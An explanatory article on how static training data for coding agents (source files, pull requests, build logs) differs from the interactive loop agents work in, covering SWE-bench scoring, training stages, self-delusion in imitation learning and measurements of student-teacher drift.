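# The mismatch between static training data and the environments where coding agents work

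## What a repository agent does and how it is trained

A repository agent is a language model that works on a software project by making tool calls, such as searching text or running tests, and reading the results. Most of the text such a model learns from is static data: source files, accepted code changes and saved logs that existed before training began and do not respond to the model's actions. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, calls the gap between this data and the agent's working conditions a distribution mismatch, meaning that the inputs a model learns from differ systematically from those it meets in use.

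### Repositories and the records around them

GitHub, the hosting site that supplies most of the data in this field, describes a repository as a project's folder, which contains all the project's files and stores each file's revision history. A commit is a saved change to one or more files. Each commit has a unique ID, so anyone can return the project to its state at that commit. A diff lists the lines that a change added and removed. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a post with its own discussion thread. A developer with a fix proposes it in a pull request, which contains one or more commits. The project's collaborators discuss the proposal and, if they accept it, merge it into the main code.

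A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of the program and compares the result with an expected value. To run a project's tests, a machine needs the right versions of the programming language and of every library the project depends on. These versions differ between projects and change over time within a project, so developers use containers to manage them. Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation with its own filesystem. The files come from an image, a package that never changes once built, so every container from the same image starts out identical. A container that holds a repository at a fixed commit, together with its dependencies, is an executable environment. If an agent damages the code inside it, the next attempt can start in a new container from the same image.

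### The interaction loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its prompt, tools and context, and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex command-line agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. If the model responds with a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can involve hundreds of calls, and each call brings the prompt closer to the limit of the context window, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one query.

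*daVinci-Dev* puts the same cycle into two lines:

```
a_t ~ π(a | h_{t-1}, q)      (the agent selects an action)
o_t ~ Obs(a_t, R)            (the environment returns an observation)
```

Here `q` is the task description, usually the text of an issue, and `R` is the state of the repository. The history `h_{t-1}` contains every earlier action with its observation, from `(a_1, o_1)` to `(a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})`. The model is the policy `π`, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the task and the history. The scaffold then draws one action (the sign `~` means "drawn from"), and the environment returns an observation `o_t`, such as the contents of a file, an error message or a test report. The new pair joins the history, and step `t+1` begins. An edit changes `R`, so the same command can later return a different observation.

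One attempt at a task is called a rollout. It produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of the task, the actions and the observations. *daVinci-Dev* adds a label `y` to the trajectory, equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer and in how much of the history they keep in the prompt, but nearly all run some version of this loop of actions and observations.

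The loop is necessary because the agent is not told at the start which files matter. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. On average, an issue has 195 words and the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the developers' own fix touches 33 lines in one or two files. In the first systems tested, which had no loop, a keyword search picked some files and the model wrote its whole fix in one go. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks, and the model had no way to search again.

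*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo commands to search, view and edit files. With these commands, the model solved 12.47% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 1.31% in the one-shot arrangement. Current models score far higher, but the comparison is still informative because the model's weights were the same in both cases. On a subset of 300 tasks, the one-shot arrangement solved 2.67%, an agent with a plain Linux shell 11%, and the agent with the special commands 18%, so a little over half of the improvement came with the shell alone. The agent with the special commands also cost eight to thirteen times as much to run as the one-shot system, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

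### A worked example

Suppose an online shop keeps its code in a repository, and a user opens this issue: "The last page of search results is missing. I get 11 products at 5 per page, but the site shows only two pages." The issue doesn't mention a file or function. The table shows one possible trajectory. Most of its action names come from the agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which can list, search, read, edit, run tests and submit. The table adds `create` for making new files.

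| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("per_page")` | Matches in `shop/views.py` (line 41) and `shop/pagination.py` (lines 1 and 2) |
| 2 | `read("shop/pagination.py")` | `def page_count(total, per_page):` followed by `return total // per_page` |
| 3 | `create("tests/test_last_page.py")`, with a test that expects `page_count(11, 5)` to equal 3 | New file saved |
| 4 | `edit`: replace `total // per_page` with `total // per_page + 1` | File saved |
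| 5 | `run_tests()` | `test_last_page` passes. `test_full_pages`, an older test, fails: for 10 products at 5 per page it expects 2 pages and gets 3 |
| 6 | `edit`: replace `total // per_page + 1` with `(total + per_page - 1) // per_page` | File saved |
| 7 | `run_tests()` | Both tests pass |
| 8 | `submit()` | The rollout ends and the scaffold collects the diff |

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so `11 // 5` gives 2 and the third page disappears. The edit at step 4 is a natural first idea, but while it fixes the case in the issue, it breaks a case that had worked before, where the products fill their pages exactly. The issue contains no hint of that second case and the agent has not opened the file with the older test, so it learns of the problem from the observation at step 5. Steps 5 and 7 are the same call with different results because the edit at step 6 changed the repository.

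Apart from the new test file, the agent submits this diff:

```diff
--- a/shop/pagination.py
+++ b/shop/pagination.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def page_count(total, per_page):
-    return total // per_page
+    return (total + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

### How SWE-bench scores a task

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected roughly 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the roughly 11,400 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. They split each of these into a test patch, which holds the changes to the tests, and a gold patch, which holds the developers' fix. They ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and kept only the candidates that installed successfully and had at least one test go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

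The two test runs also determine how a fix is graded. Tests that fail without the gold patch and pass with it go on a list called FAIL_TO_PASS, and they check whether a fix solves the issue. Tests that pass both times go on PASS_TO_PASS, and they check that a fix has not broken anything else. If the shop's bug were a SWE-bench task, the developers' pull request would contain their own test for 11 products, which would be on FAIL_TO_PASS, while `test_full_pages` would be on PASS_TO_PASS.

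The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the scoring tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), but it can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones. After the agent submits, the scoring software restores the original commit, applies the test patch and the agent's diff, and runs the tests. The current version does this in a container, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a diff that the software cannot apply. There is no partial credit, so if the agent in the example had submitted after step 4, it would have scored zero even though it had fixed the reported bug.

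The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves:

```
resolve rate = resolved tasks / all tasks
```

SWE-agent's score of 12.47%, for example, means it solved 286 of 2,294 tasks. Papers also call this percentage pass@1 because the agent gets one attempt per task. Results vary somewhat between runs, so *daVinci-Dev* reports the average of four runs, each limited to 100 steps and 128,000 tokens of context. The score depends only on the final diff, so an agent that wrote the correct line immediately and never ran a test would score the same as the one in the table.

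Many training studies report results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI selected the subset after 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the versions other groups have since built for more programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks.

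### The stages of training

Most of a model's training consists of next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, written `θ`, to reduce the loss

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t-1})
```

where `x_t` is the token that actually stands at position `t`. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. A model that trains on the repaired `shop/pagination.py` therefore learns to expect `(total + per_page - 1)` after the words that precede it in the file.

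**Pretraining** applies this to a huge and varied collection of text, in which the code traditionally consists of separate source files. Pretraining teaches the model to use natural and programming languages and gives it much general knowledge.

The next stage is **mid-training**, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final training on a target task. Mid-training uses less data than pretraining but more than the final stage. The data are more specialised than in pretraining, often code, mathematics or instruction-style text, and developers usually mix in some general pretraining text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as strengthening particular abilities, such as coding and handling long contexts, while preserving general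 ones. For coding models, developers have taken much of this data from pull requests, often splitting them into separate exercises such as finding the right file or writing the edit. Training normally still uses next-token prediction, though *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) adds reinforcement learning at this stage.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs, again by predicting their tokens. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the open model CodeLlama on issues paired with the developers' fixes. They collected 19,000 pairs from 37 repositories and used the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. The model received an issue with the relevant files and learned to write the gold patch directly, without searching or running tests. Today the examples for a repository agent are usually whole trajectories from a stronger model, often only the successful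 ones. If a stronger model had produced the trajectory in the table, the student would learn to write `search("per_page")` after reading the issue, and to write the second edit after reading the failure report. These datasets are small. *daVinci-Dev* used 0.7 billion tokens of successful trajectories for SFT, compared with 73.1 billion tokens for mid-training.

**Reinforcement learning** (RL) needs no example outputs. The model attempts a task in an executable environment, usually several times, and the tests determine a reward `r`, for instance 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights so as to increase the average reward over the model's own rollouts:

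```
maximise  E[ r(τ) ]   over trajectories τ that the policy π produces
```

This makes the actions in well-rewarded rollouts more likely and those in poorly rewarded ones less likely. For the shop's bug, a rollout that ended after step 4 would earn 0 and the full one would earn 1. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that RL requires only a reward signal but is harder to keep stable than SFT. Each task also needs a working container and usable tests, which take considerable effort to set up for most repositories. In the usual training sequence, RL is the first stage in which the observations in the model's context are responses to its own actions.

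## What files, pull requests and recorded logs leave out

How much a model can learn about the shop's pagination bug depends on which record of the repair is in its training data. The final version of `shop/pagination.py` contains the line `return (total + per_page - 1) // per_page`, with no sign that it was ever wrong. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), which proposes using language models to regenerate the steps behind a finished repository, calls such a repository the "terminal state of an intricate intellectual process". A diff adds the old line, and the linked issue adds the user's complaint. The model then has the problem and its solution, but no record of the steps in between.

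### Five records of one repair

The table lists what each kind of record would keep if someone had repaired the bug through the steps in the worked example.

| Record | Search steps | Reading | Failed attempts | Real observations | Responses to other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final source file | None | None | None | None | None |
| Diff with its issue | None | None | None | None | None |
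| Commit sequence | None | None | The `+ 1` version, if the developer committed it | None | None |
| Build log | None | None | The failure of `test_full_pages`, if the developer pushed the `+ 1` version | Test output | None |
| Agent trajectory | `search("per_page")` | `shop/pagination.py` | The `+ 1` edit | The result of every call | None |

A commit sequence can hold only the intermediate versions that the developer chose to save. *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories* (Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, 2012) measured how much is missing, using a tool that recorded 1,652 hours of work in the code editors of 24 Java developers. Among the 15 developers whose commits the tool could follow, 37% of code changes never reached version control, because the developer changed the same piece of code again before the next commit. Of these lost changes, 78% were real edits, and the rest were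 undone changes or lines commented out or back in. The tool also recorded 9,639 test sessions, which version control does not store. The sample is small and old, so the exact percentage may not apply to the repositories in today's training sets. But the `+ 1` edit would be lost in the same way if the developer ran the tests and fixed it before committing.

Many projects also run their tests automatically on a server after each change. The server's build log contains real observations, including error messages and test reports. If the developer had pushed the `+ 1` version, the log would show `test_full_pages` failing. If the developer had run the tests locally and fixed the error before pushing, the log would show only passing tests. Moriconi, Durieux and colleagues (2025) report in *GHALogs* that GitHub deletes these logs after 90 days by default. They saved about 513,000 from 25,000 repositories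 before the logs expired.

Of these records, an agent's trajectory keeps the most information. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the additional information is useful. It had review agents look for problems in 339 code changes written by coding agents, and compared their findings with a model-generated list of known problems. Reviewers with the diff and the repository found 23.0% of the listed problems on average. With the full trajectory they found 25.9%, though they improved in only four of six setups. With a condensed version that linked each point to its evidence in the trajectory, they found 30.4%. The trajectories therefore contained information that the reviewers did not get from the finished code, but much of it was hard to find in long command output.

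Even a file presented as a complete log may not accurately record what the agent did. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined public logs from TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. To score a task, the benchmark's software replays the correct actions through the function that records the agent's actions, which adds them to the agent's record. The error affects 68% of 2,334 records for airline tasks. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appears even though the agent made no tool calls. A model trained on these logs would learn partly from actions that the scoring software added.

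### Four differences from the agent's working conditions

The simplest difference is that steps and observations are missing. A model that trains on the shop's diff practices writing the new line, but not choosing `search("per_page")` or picking the right file from the results, because the diff contains neither the search nor its results.

Most records also show only successful end states. A merged pull request normally passes the project's tests, and developers who build training sets often discard trajectories that fail. The trajectories they keep can still contain failures from which the agent recovered. The one in the worked example ends in success, so a filter for success would keep it, along with the failed test at step 5 and the agent's correction at step 6. A source file or a diff usually shows neither recovered nor unrecovered failures.

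Covariate shift can occur even when the records are complete and include failures. Suppose a student model edits `shop/views.py` by mistake, a mistake its teacher never made. The student's context now contains a broken file and an unfamiliar error message, and no training example covers what to do next. This makes another mistake more likely, so errors can compound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning to act from fixed records, calls this distributional shift and counts it among the field's central challenges.

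The agent may also work through a different interface from the one in the records. In an NVIDIA study, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) counted the tool names in 859,000 trajectories from many scaffolds. The two most frequent names, `bash` and `execute_bash`, refer to similar tools and had about 3.6 million calls each. One of the study's models scored from 42.1% to 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold. Familiarity can't explain the whole range, because some scaffolds are better than others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model, also found that mismatched tool definitions substantially reduce an agent's performance. Its developers converted older logs to the target format, which requires no new rollouts. But conversion doesn't add missing observations or reduce covariate shift.

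### Why a complete log is still static

A complete trajectory contains the environment's responses only to the actions that the agent took. At step 4 of the worked example, the agent wrote `total // per_page + 1`. Another model might write `math.ceil(total / per_page)` without importing `math`, and the tests would stop with a `NameError`. The log doesn't contain that error or show how to recover from it. If five sensible actions were available at each of the eight steps, there would be 5⁸ = 390,625 possible sequences, and the log would cover one of them.

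Build logs have the same limit on a smaller scale. Moriconi and colleagues explain that, by default, a job on GitHub's servers stops at the first step that fails. Its log therefore has no output for the later steps, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether they would have passed.

Levine and colleagues describe learning from fixed records as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical report from DeepMind, explains why a collection of logs, however large, does not in general contain the answers. If a model in training chooses a different first action from the one in the log, the rest of the log no longer applies, because its observations followed from the recorded action. The developers could switch to a log that begins with the model's action, but that log may come from a different situation,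 such as a repository with the same files but a different bug. According to the report, the problem would remain even if the collection contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the logs do not record which hidden situation each sequence came from.

Getting the missing responses requires running the actions in the environment itself. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tried to rebuild environments from logs of real users' sessions with coding agents. The logs contained the outputs of tool calls but no copy of the user's files or installed software. Recovery agents restored the files that appeared in the log and inferred the rest. *Trace2Eval* then repeated the recorded tool calls in the rebuilt environment and had a model rate how well each result agreed with the original, from 0 to 1. The mean rating was high, at 0.92, but it covers only the recorded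 calls. A rebuilt workspace could reproduce all of them and still be wrong in a file that the original agent never opened.

### When a model treats its own guesses as evidence

Ortega and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem, which is that a model trained to predict logs can treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

An expert's actions can reflect information that the log of their work leaves out. A developer who opens `shop/views.py` first when looking for a bug may have a reason that wasn't recorded, such as an error on their screen or long experience with the project. A model that predicts such logs well will learn that after someone opens `views.py`, the bug is probably in that file. This inference is sound for developers, but it fails when the model itself opened the file on a guess, because it had no such reason for its choice.

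The report's basic example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of this expert, but without the expert's knowledge, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, because the chosen box always did in its training data, even though the correct probability is one half.

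In symbols, let `θ` be the hidden fact, `a` the model's action and `o` the observation that follows. The sign `∝` means "proportional to":

```
P(θ | a, o)      ∝  P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)    (own action counts as evidence)
P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝  P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)               (own action does not count)
```

The notation `do(a)`, from the study of causality, marks an action that the model chose without knowing `θ`. The two lines differ only in the factor `P(a | θ)`, the probability that the expert would take this action if `θ` were true. A model trained to predict logs uses the first line, but acting well requires the second.

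A calculation for the shop's bug shows how large the effect can be. Suppose such bugs are equally common in `views.py` and `pagination.py`, and that each action by a developer in the logs has a 90% chance of being in the right file. The model has read only the issue and opens `views.py` by chance. The table gives the probability it would then assign to the bug being in `views.py`.

| What has happened | Own actions count as evidence | Own actions do not count |
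|---|---|---|
| The model has read the issue | 50% | 50% |
| It opens `views.py` and finds no clue | 90% | 50% |
| It edits `views.py` and again gets no informative result | 99% | 50% |
| It gets a test result that is 99 times as likely if the bug is in `pagination.py` | 45% | 1% |

After the first action, the model's next action would also be in `views.py` with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, although the first action provided no evidence about where the bug is. After two actions, the odds in favour of `views.py` are 81 to 1. The test result is strong evidence against `views.py`, but it only changes the odds to 81 to 99, which is close to even.

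Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knew the best arm and chose it 60% of the time. In three simulations of twenty rounds, the model counted its own choices as evidence, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of them. In three other simulations, it did not count its own choices and ended up playing mostly the best arm. Six short runs illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it occurs.

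The problem disappears if the log contains everything the expert's choices depended on, because the expert's action then gives no additional information about `θ` and the two formulas agree. The problem also becomes negligible if the observations reveal the hidden fact. In the shop example, a test result that could not occur if the bug were in `views.py` would bring both estimates to zero.

Changing how the model is trained can also help. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose its own actions while an expert who knows `θ` indicates at each point what they would have done. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this feedback, because the expert has to respond to situations the model reached. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) adds that training on logs first can still be worthwhile. The model learns the structure of the task from the logs, and a smaller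 amount of training under the right conditions can remove the delusion later.

Self-delusion and covariate shift are separate problems. A model that predicted the expert's actions perfectly would have little trouble with covariate shift but, according to Ortega and colleagues, would still be subject to self-delusion, no matter how capable it was or how much data it had.

For repository agents, the argument applies most clearly to records of human work, which omit the developer's screen, memory and conversations. It applies less to trajectories from a teacher model that had the same prompt and observations the student will have. Reconstructing records can also introduce the problem. *daVinci-Dev*, for example, uses the final diff to choose which files to present as relevant, so every file in its reconstructed examples needs a change. A model trained only on such examples might treat having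 opened a file as a sign that the file needs editing. The practical effect is unclear, because Ortega and colleagues tested slot machines, not coding agents. An agent that runs informative tests should correct many such mistakes. The risk is greater early in a task, while the agent is still searching.

### How well daVinci-Dev's statement of the problem holds up

*daVinci-Dev* claims that traditional training data consists mostly of finished artifacts, without the pairs of actions and observations that an agent works with. Singhal and colleagues likewise write that pretraining corpora usually contain "almost no agent interactions", citing NVIDIA's own corpus as an example. *SPT* (2026), a study of training on written instructions for agents, states that complete tool-use processes rarely appear in naturally collected text. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor *SPT* gives a count.

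*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to search about 250,000 passages, sampled from a large collection of web text, for multi-step procedures. About 14% of the passages contained one. These passages described how to do something, such as claim a hospital reimbursement, but did not record anyone doing it. To turn them into trajectories, Xu and colleagues had a language model invent the tools and their outputs.

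Public text contains some real feedback. *World of Logs* (2026) collects software logs from issue reports, GitHub repositories and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, along with descriptions of what the user expected and what happened instead. A debugging thread may also include a suggested fix, the error it caused and a second suggestion. *daVinci-Dev* therefore overstates its case in saying that finished artifacts "bear no resemblance" to interactive work and in treating them as nearly all that public text contains.

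The amount of feedback still seems small. In the mid-training mixture of Singhal and colleagues, pull requests and issues make up 40.8% of the tokens, while build and system logs make up 1.2%. A large part of that 1.2% comes from supercomputers and other systems unrelated to testing code changes. These shares reflect the researchers' choices, though, not the composition of the web.

The claim is also becoming dated. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data included tool-use trajectories, some from simulated environments and some from its developers' own reinforcement learning runs. *No Second Run* (2026) sets out a plan to scale such data to hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens.

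*daVinci-Dev* argues that a pull request shows which files changed but not how the developer found them, what they read first or how test results shaped later edits. The recordings by Negara and colleagues support this, since more than a third of changes and all local test runs were missing from version control. A pull request with several commits still preserves some of the order of the work, and review comments can record why a first version was inadequate. *daVinci-Dev* uses both to reconstruct the process.

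Another part of the argument is that even records with a realistic sequence of steps typically show only success, without the failed checks and error messages along the way. This is true of most merged code and many fine-tuning sets, but build logs are an exception. Moriconi and colleagues collected runs that failed or timed out as well as those that succeeded. However, the log of a failed run covers only one version of the code and does not include the edit that fixed it. To recover the whole sequence, someone would have to match the log with the commits before and after it.

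*daVinci-Dev* concludes from these points that training on static snapshots leaves models unprepared for interactive work, so they have to learn it in the final stages of training. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues bears on this claim. They gave copies of one base model different mid-training, then identical fine-tuning on agent trajectories. Without mid-training, the model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified. With 100 billion tokens of repositories, pull requests and other natural data, it solved 60.5%. When the same number of tokens also included agent trajectories, it solved 63.5%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a similar pattern, in which a model with tool-use data in its pretraining was more stable in later reinforcement learning and reached a higher level.

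These results suggest that interaction data is useful early in training, but they don't show why. Each NVIDIA score comes from a single training run. The trajectories also came from capable models, so the student may have benefited from those models' coding skill as well as from the observations. "Unprepared" is also a strong word for an effect of this size. *daVinci-Dev*'s larger model reached 56.6% after fine-tuning on successful trajectories alone, compared with 58.5% when the special mid-training came first.

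## How the mismatch shows in an agent's behaviour

The resolve rate counts an agent's failures but doesn't show where in a run they begin. The early steps are worth examining because covariate shift can multiply a small mistake, and the theory of imitation learning, which studies agents that learn by copying an expert, shows by how much.

### Why errors compound

Suppose a student model trained on a teacher's trajectories takes a wrong action 1% of the time in situations the teacher met. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the student would take an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong actions in a 50-step task.

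Now suppose the student never recovers from a mistake. It is still on course after step `t` only if it has made no mistake so far, which has a probability of 0.99^t. The expected number of steps off course is then

```
Σ (1 − 0.99^t), for t = 1 to 50  ≈  10.9
```

About 60% of such runs contain no mistake. In the others, the student spends nearly 28 of its 50 steps off course. The table shows that recovery helps even when it isn't instant. It gives the average number of steps off course for tasks of different lengths, all with a 1% error rate.

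| Steps in the task | Recovers at once | 20% chance of recovering at each step | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 37.2 |

When the task grows from 50 to 100 steps, the loss roughly doubles for an agent that can recover and more than triples for one that can't.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this holds generally: the guarantee for a student that only copies its teacher worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

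```
J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε
```

Here `J` is the expected total cost of a run, `T` is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate `ε` is the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's in situations that the teacher reached. The chance that the student ever departs from the teacher's path is at most `Tε`. After that, it can lose at most 1 per step for at most `T` steps, so the expected extra cost is at most `T²ε`. For the 50-step task the bound is 25. The calculated loss of 10.9 is lower mainly because a mistake can affect only the steps that remain. Ross and Bagnell also found a task in which the extra cost does grow with `T²`, so the bound is not just a product of loose reasoning.

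Ross and colleagues also give a better bound, `uTε`, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. It requires a low error rate in the situations that the student itself reaches, which training on the teacher's trajectories does not ensure. The factor `u` is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. In the shop example, the `+ 1` edit added two steps, another edit and another test run. An agent that deleted the only copy of a data file might never finish the task, and `u` could then be as large as the number of steps left.

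Agents can often recover from mistakes in a repository, because they can undo edits and the tests reveal many errors. But undoing an edit restores only the files. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) points out that covariate shift can also occur in the history of the run. The mistaken edit and the failed test remain in that history after the agent has repaired the file, so the student model still faces a history unlike the ones it trained on.

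The theory is also pessimistic because it counts every departure from the teacher as an error. If the student searches for `page_count` where the teacher searched for `per_page`, the difference adds to `ε` even though both searches lead to the same file.

### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. It leaves open how low that rate will be after training on long trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra took up this question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and reached a much more favourable answer. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. If a student trains with the usual next-token loss on `n` complete trajectories from the teacher, then with a probability of at least `1 − δ`

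```
D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π| / δ) / n
```

`D` is the Hellinger distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions of trajectories. It is 0 if both models produce every trajectory with the same probability. `|Π|` is the number of different policies the student could end up with after training. The formula doesn't include the task's length. If every finished trajectory receives a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a resolved task, the student's average score is at most `D` below the teacher's. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the bound on `D`.

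Both results can be true because the next-token loss adds up over the whole trajectory. A student that errs on 1% of steps departs from the teacher in about 40% of 50-step runs. To do as well on 100-step runs, it must err on only about 0.5% of steps, and the loss on longer trajectories pushes its error rate down towards that level. The earlier theorem holds `ε` fixed while `T` grows, so it doesn't include this effect.

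The favourable result holds only if training finds the best fit to the data and uses the logarithmic loss. Foster and his co-workers found that results with other common losses depend more heavily on task length. The set of possible policies must also not grow as the task gets longer, and it doesn't when one network handles every step. Most importantly, the student must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly.

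A small model that learns from a much larger one may well fail this last condition. Rohatgi and colleagues give this example and prove that the dependence on length can return when the condition fails. Even if some available student has a squared distance of only `ε²` from the teacher (here `ε` measures distance, not the error rate), next-token training can select one whose squared distance grows like `ε²T`, up to its maximum. If the smallest possible squared distance is 0.001 and the length is 100, the selected student's squared distance could be 0.1, give or take a constant factor.

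A different token-by-token loss would not solve the problem. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this worst case. A known statistical method avoids it, so the necessary information is in the data, but the method is impractical to compute. They also mention student models that see less than their teacher did, which could happen to a repository agent if its scaffold removes older observations from the prompt.

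These theorems describe only the worst case, so they can't predict how quickly a particular student will go off course in a repository. Two studies have tried to measure this.

### Two measurements of drift

Lauffer and colleagues compared two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher whose trajectories both had trained on. They collected 50 rollouts per model on 10 randomly chosen bug-fixing tasks. At every turn, they used an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, to convert the whole history so far into 4,096 numbers. They then summarised groups of 10 rollouts by their mean `μ` and their spread `Σ`, and calculated the Fréchet distance between student and teacher:

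```
d² = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½ )
```

The distance between a student's histories and the teacher's is small if the two groups have similar averages and vary in similar ways. It dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Both students moved away from the teacher as their runs went on, even though they had trained to imitate it.

Ten rollouts are very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions, but noise alone can't explain the rise, because the distance between two random groups of the teacher's own rollouts stayed very low. The distance is harder to interpret, since it reflects differences in wording as well as in which files the agent opened. Each history also contains all earlier turns, so an early difference remains in every later comparison. Because runs end at different times, comparisons at later turns presumably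 include only the runs that were still going, which may be the ones in trouble. Lauffer and colleagues did not test whether the rollouts that drifted furthest were also the ones that failed.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured something closer to the theory, namely how much student and teacher disagree about the next token in situations that the student reached. Their student had 4 billion parameters and their teacher 30 billion. The student attempted 100 tasks once each, and they calculated the reverse KL divergence at every token and averaged it:

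```
D_KL = Σ_a p_student(a) · log( p_student(a) / p_teacher(a) )
```

The sum runs over all next tokens `a`, and the result is zero if the two models agree. At the start, the average divergence was about 0.27, which means that the student gave the tokens it wrote about 1.3 times the probability the teacher would have. Under SFT on successful teacher trajectories, the divergence fell to 0.10 as the number of training samples grew, then rose to about 0.126.

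Li and colleagues attribute this rebound to covariate shift, meaning that the student had learned to behave in the teacher's situations, but more training on them made it worse in its own. They report in support that divergence stayed near 0.10 when they trained the student partly on situations it had reached itself. Overfitting could also explain the rebound, since the student went through just 684 SFT trajectories three times. Measuring the same divergence on the teacher's trajectories would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues give figures only for the student's runs. If divergence kept falling on the teacher's trajectories while rising on the student's runs, covariate shift would be the better explanation.

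Even after the rebound, the divergence was less than half its starting value, so SFT had brought the student much closer to its teacher overall. This measure averages over all turns, so it can't show whether disagreement grows within a run. The study by Lauffer and colleagues shows such growth, but not whether it does harm.

### What failed runs look like

Both studies also used a language model to classify failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by their main cause, with one cause per run. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 and gave it the last 20 turns of each run, while Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7. The table compares students before and after training on teacher trajectories, though the 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 of them before the first measurement.

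| | 32B student (Lauffer and colleagues) | After 3,000 more trajectories | 4B student (Li and colleagues) | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no submission | 21.3% of failures | 17.6% of failures | 47.9% of all tasks | 2.4% of all tasks |
| *Causes among submitted failures* | | | | |
| Wrong solution | 44.7% | 59.7% | 74.3% | 55.8% |
| Wrong file | 2.7% | 4.9% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Syntax error (4B: also runtime errors) | 7.1% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 20.3% |
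| Instructions not followed | 40.8% | 22.8% | no such category | no such category |
| *Causes among runs with no submission* | | | | |
| Stuck in a loop | 58.0% | 50.0% | 16.0% | unreliable |
| Context too long | 17.4% | 16.1% | 29.4% | unreliable |
| Error in using a tool | 24.6% | 33.9% | 3.8% | unreliable |
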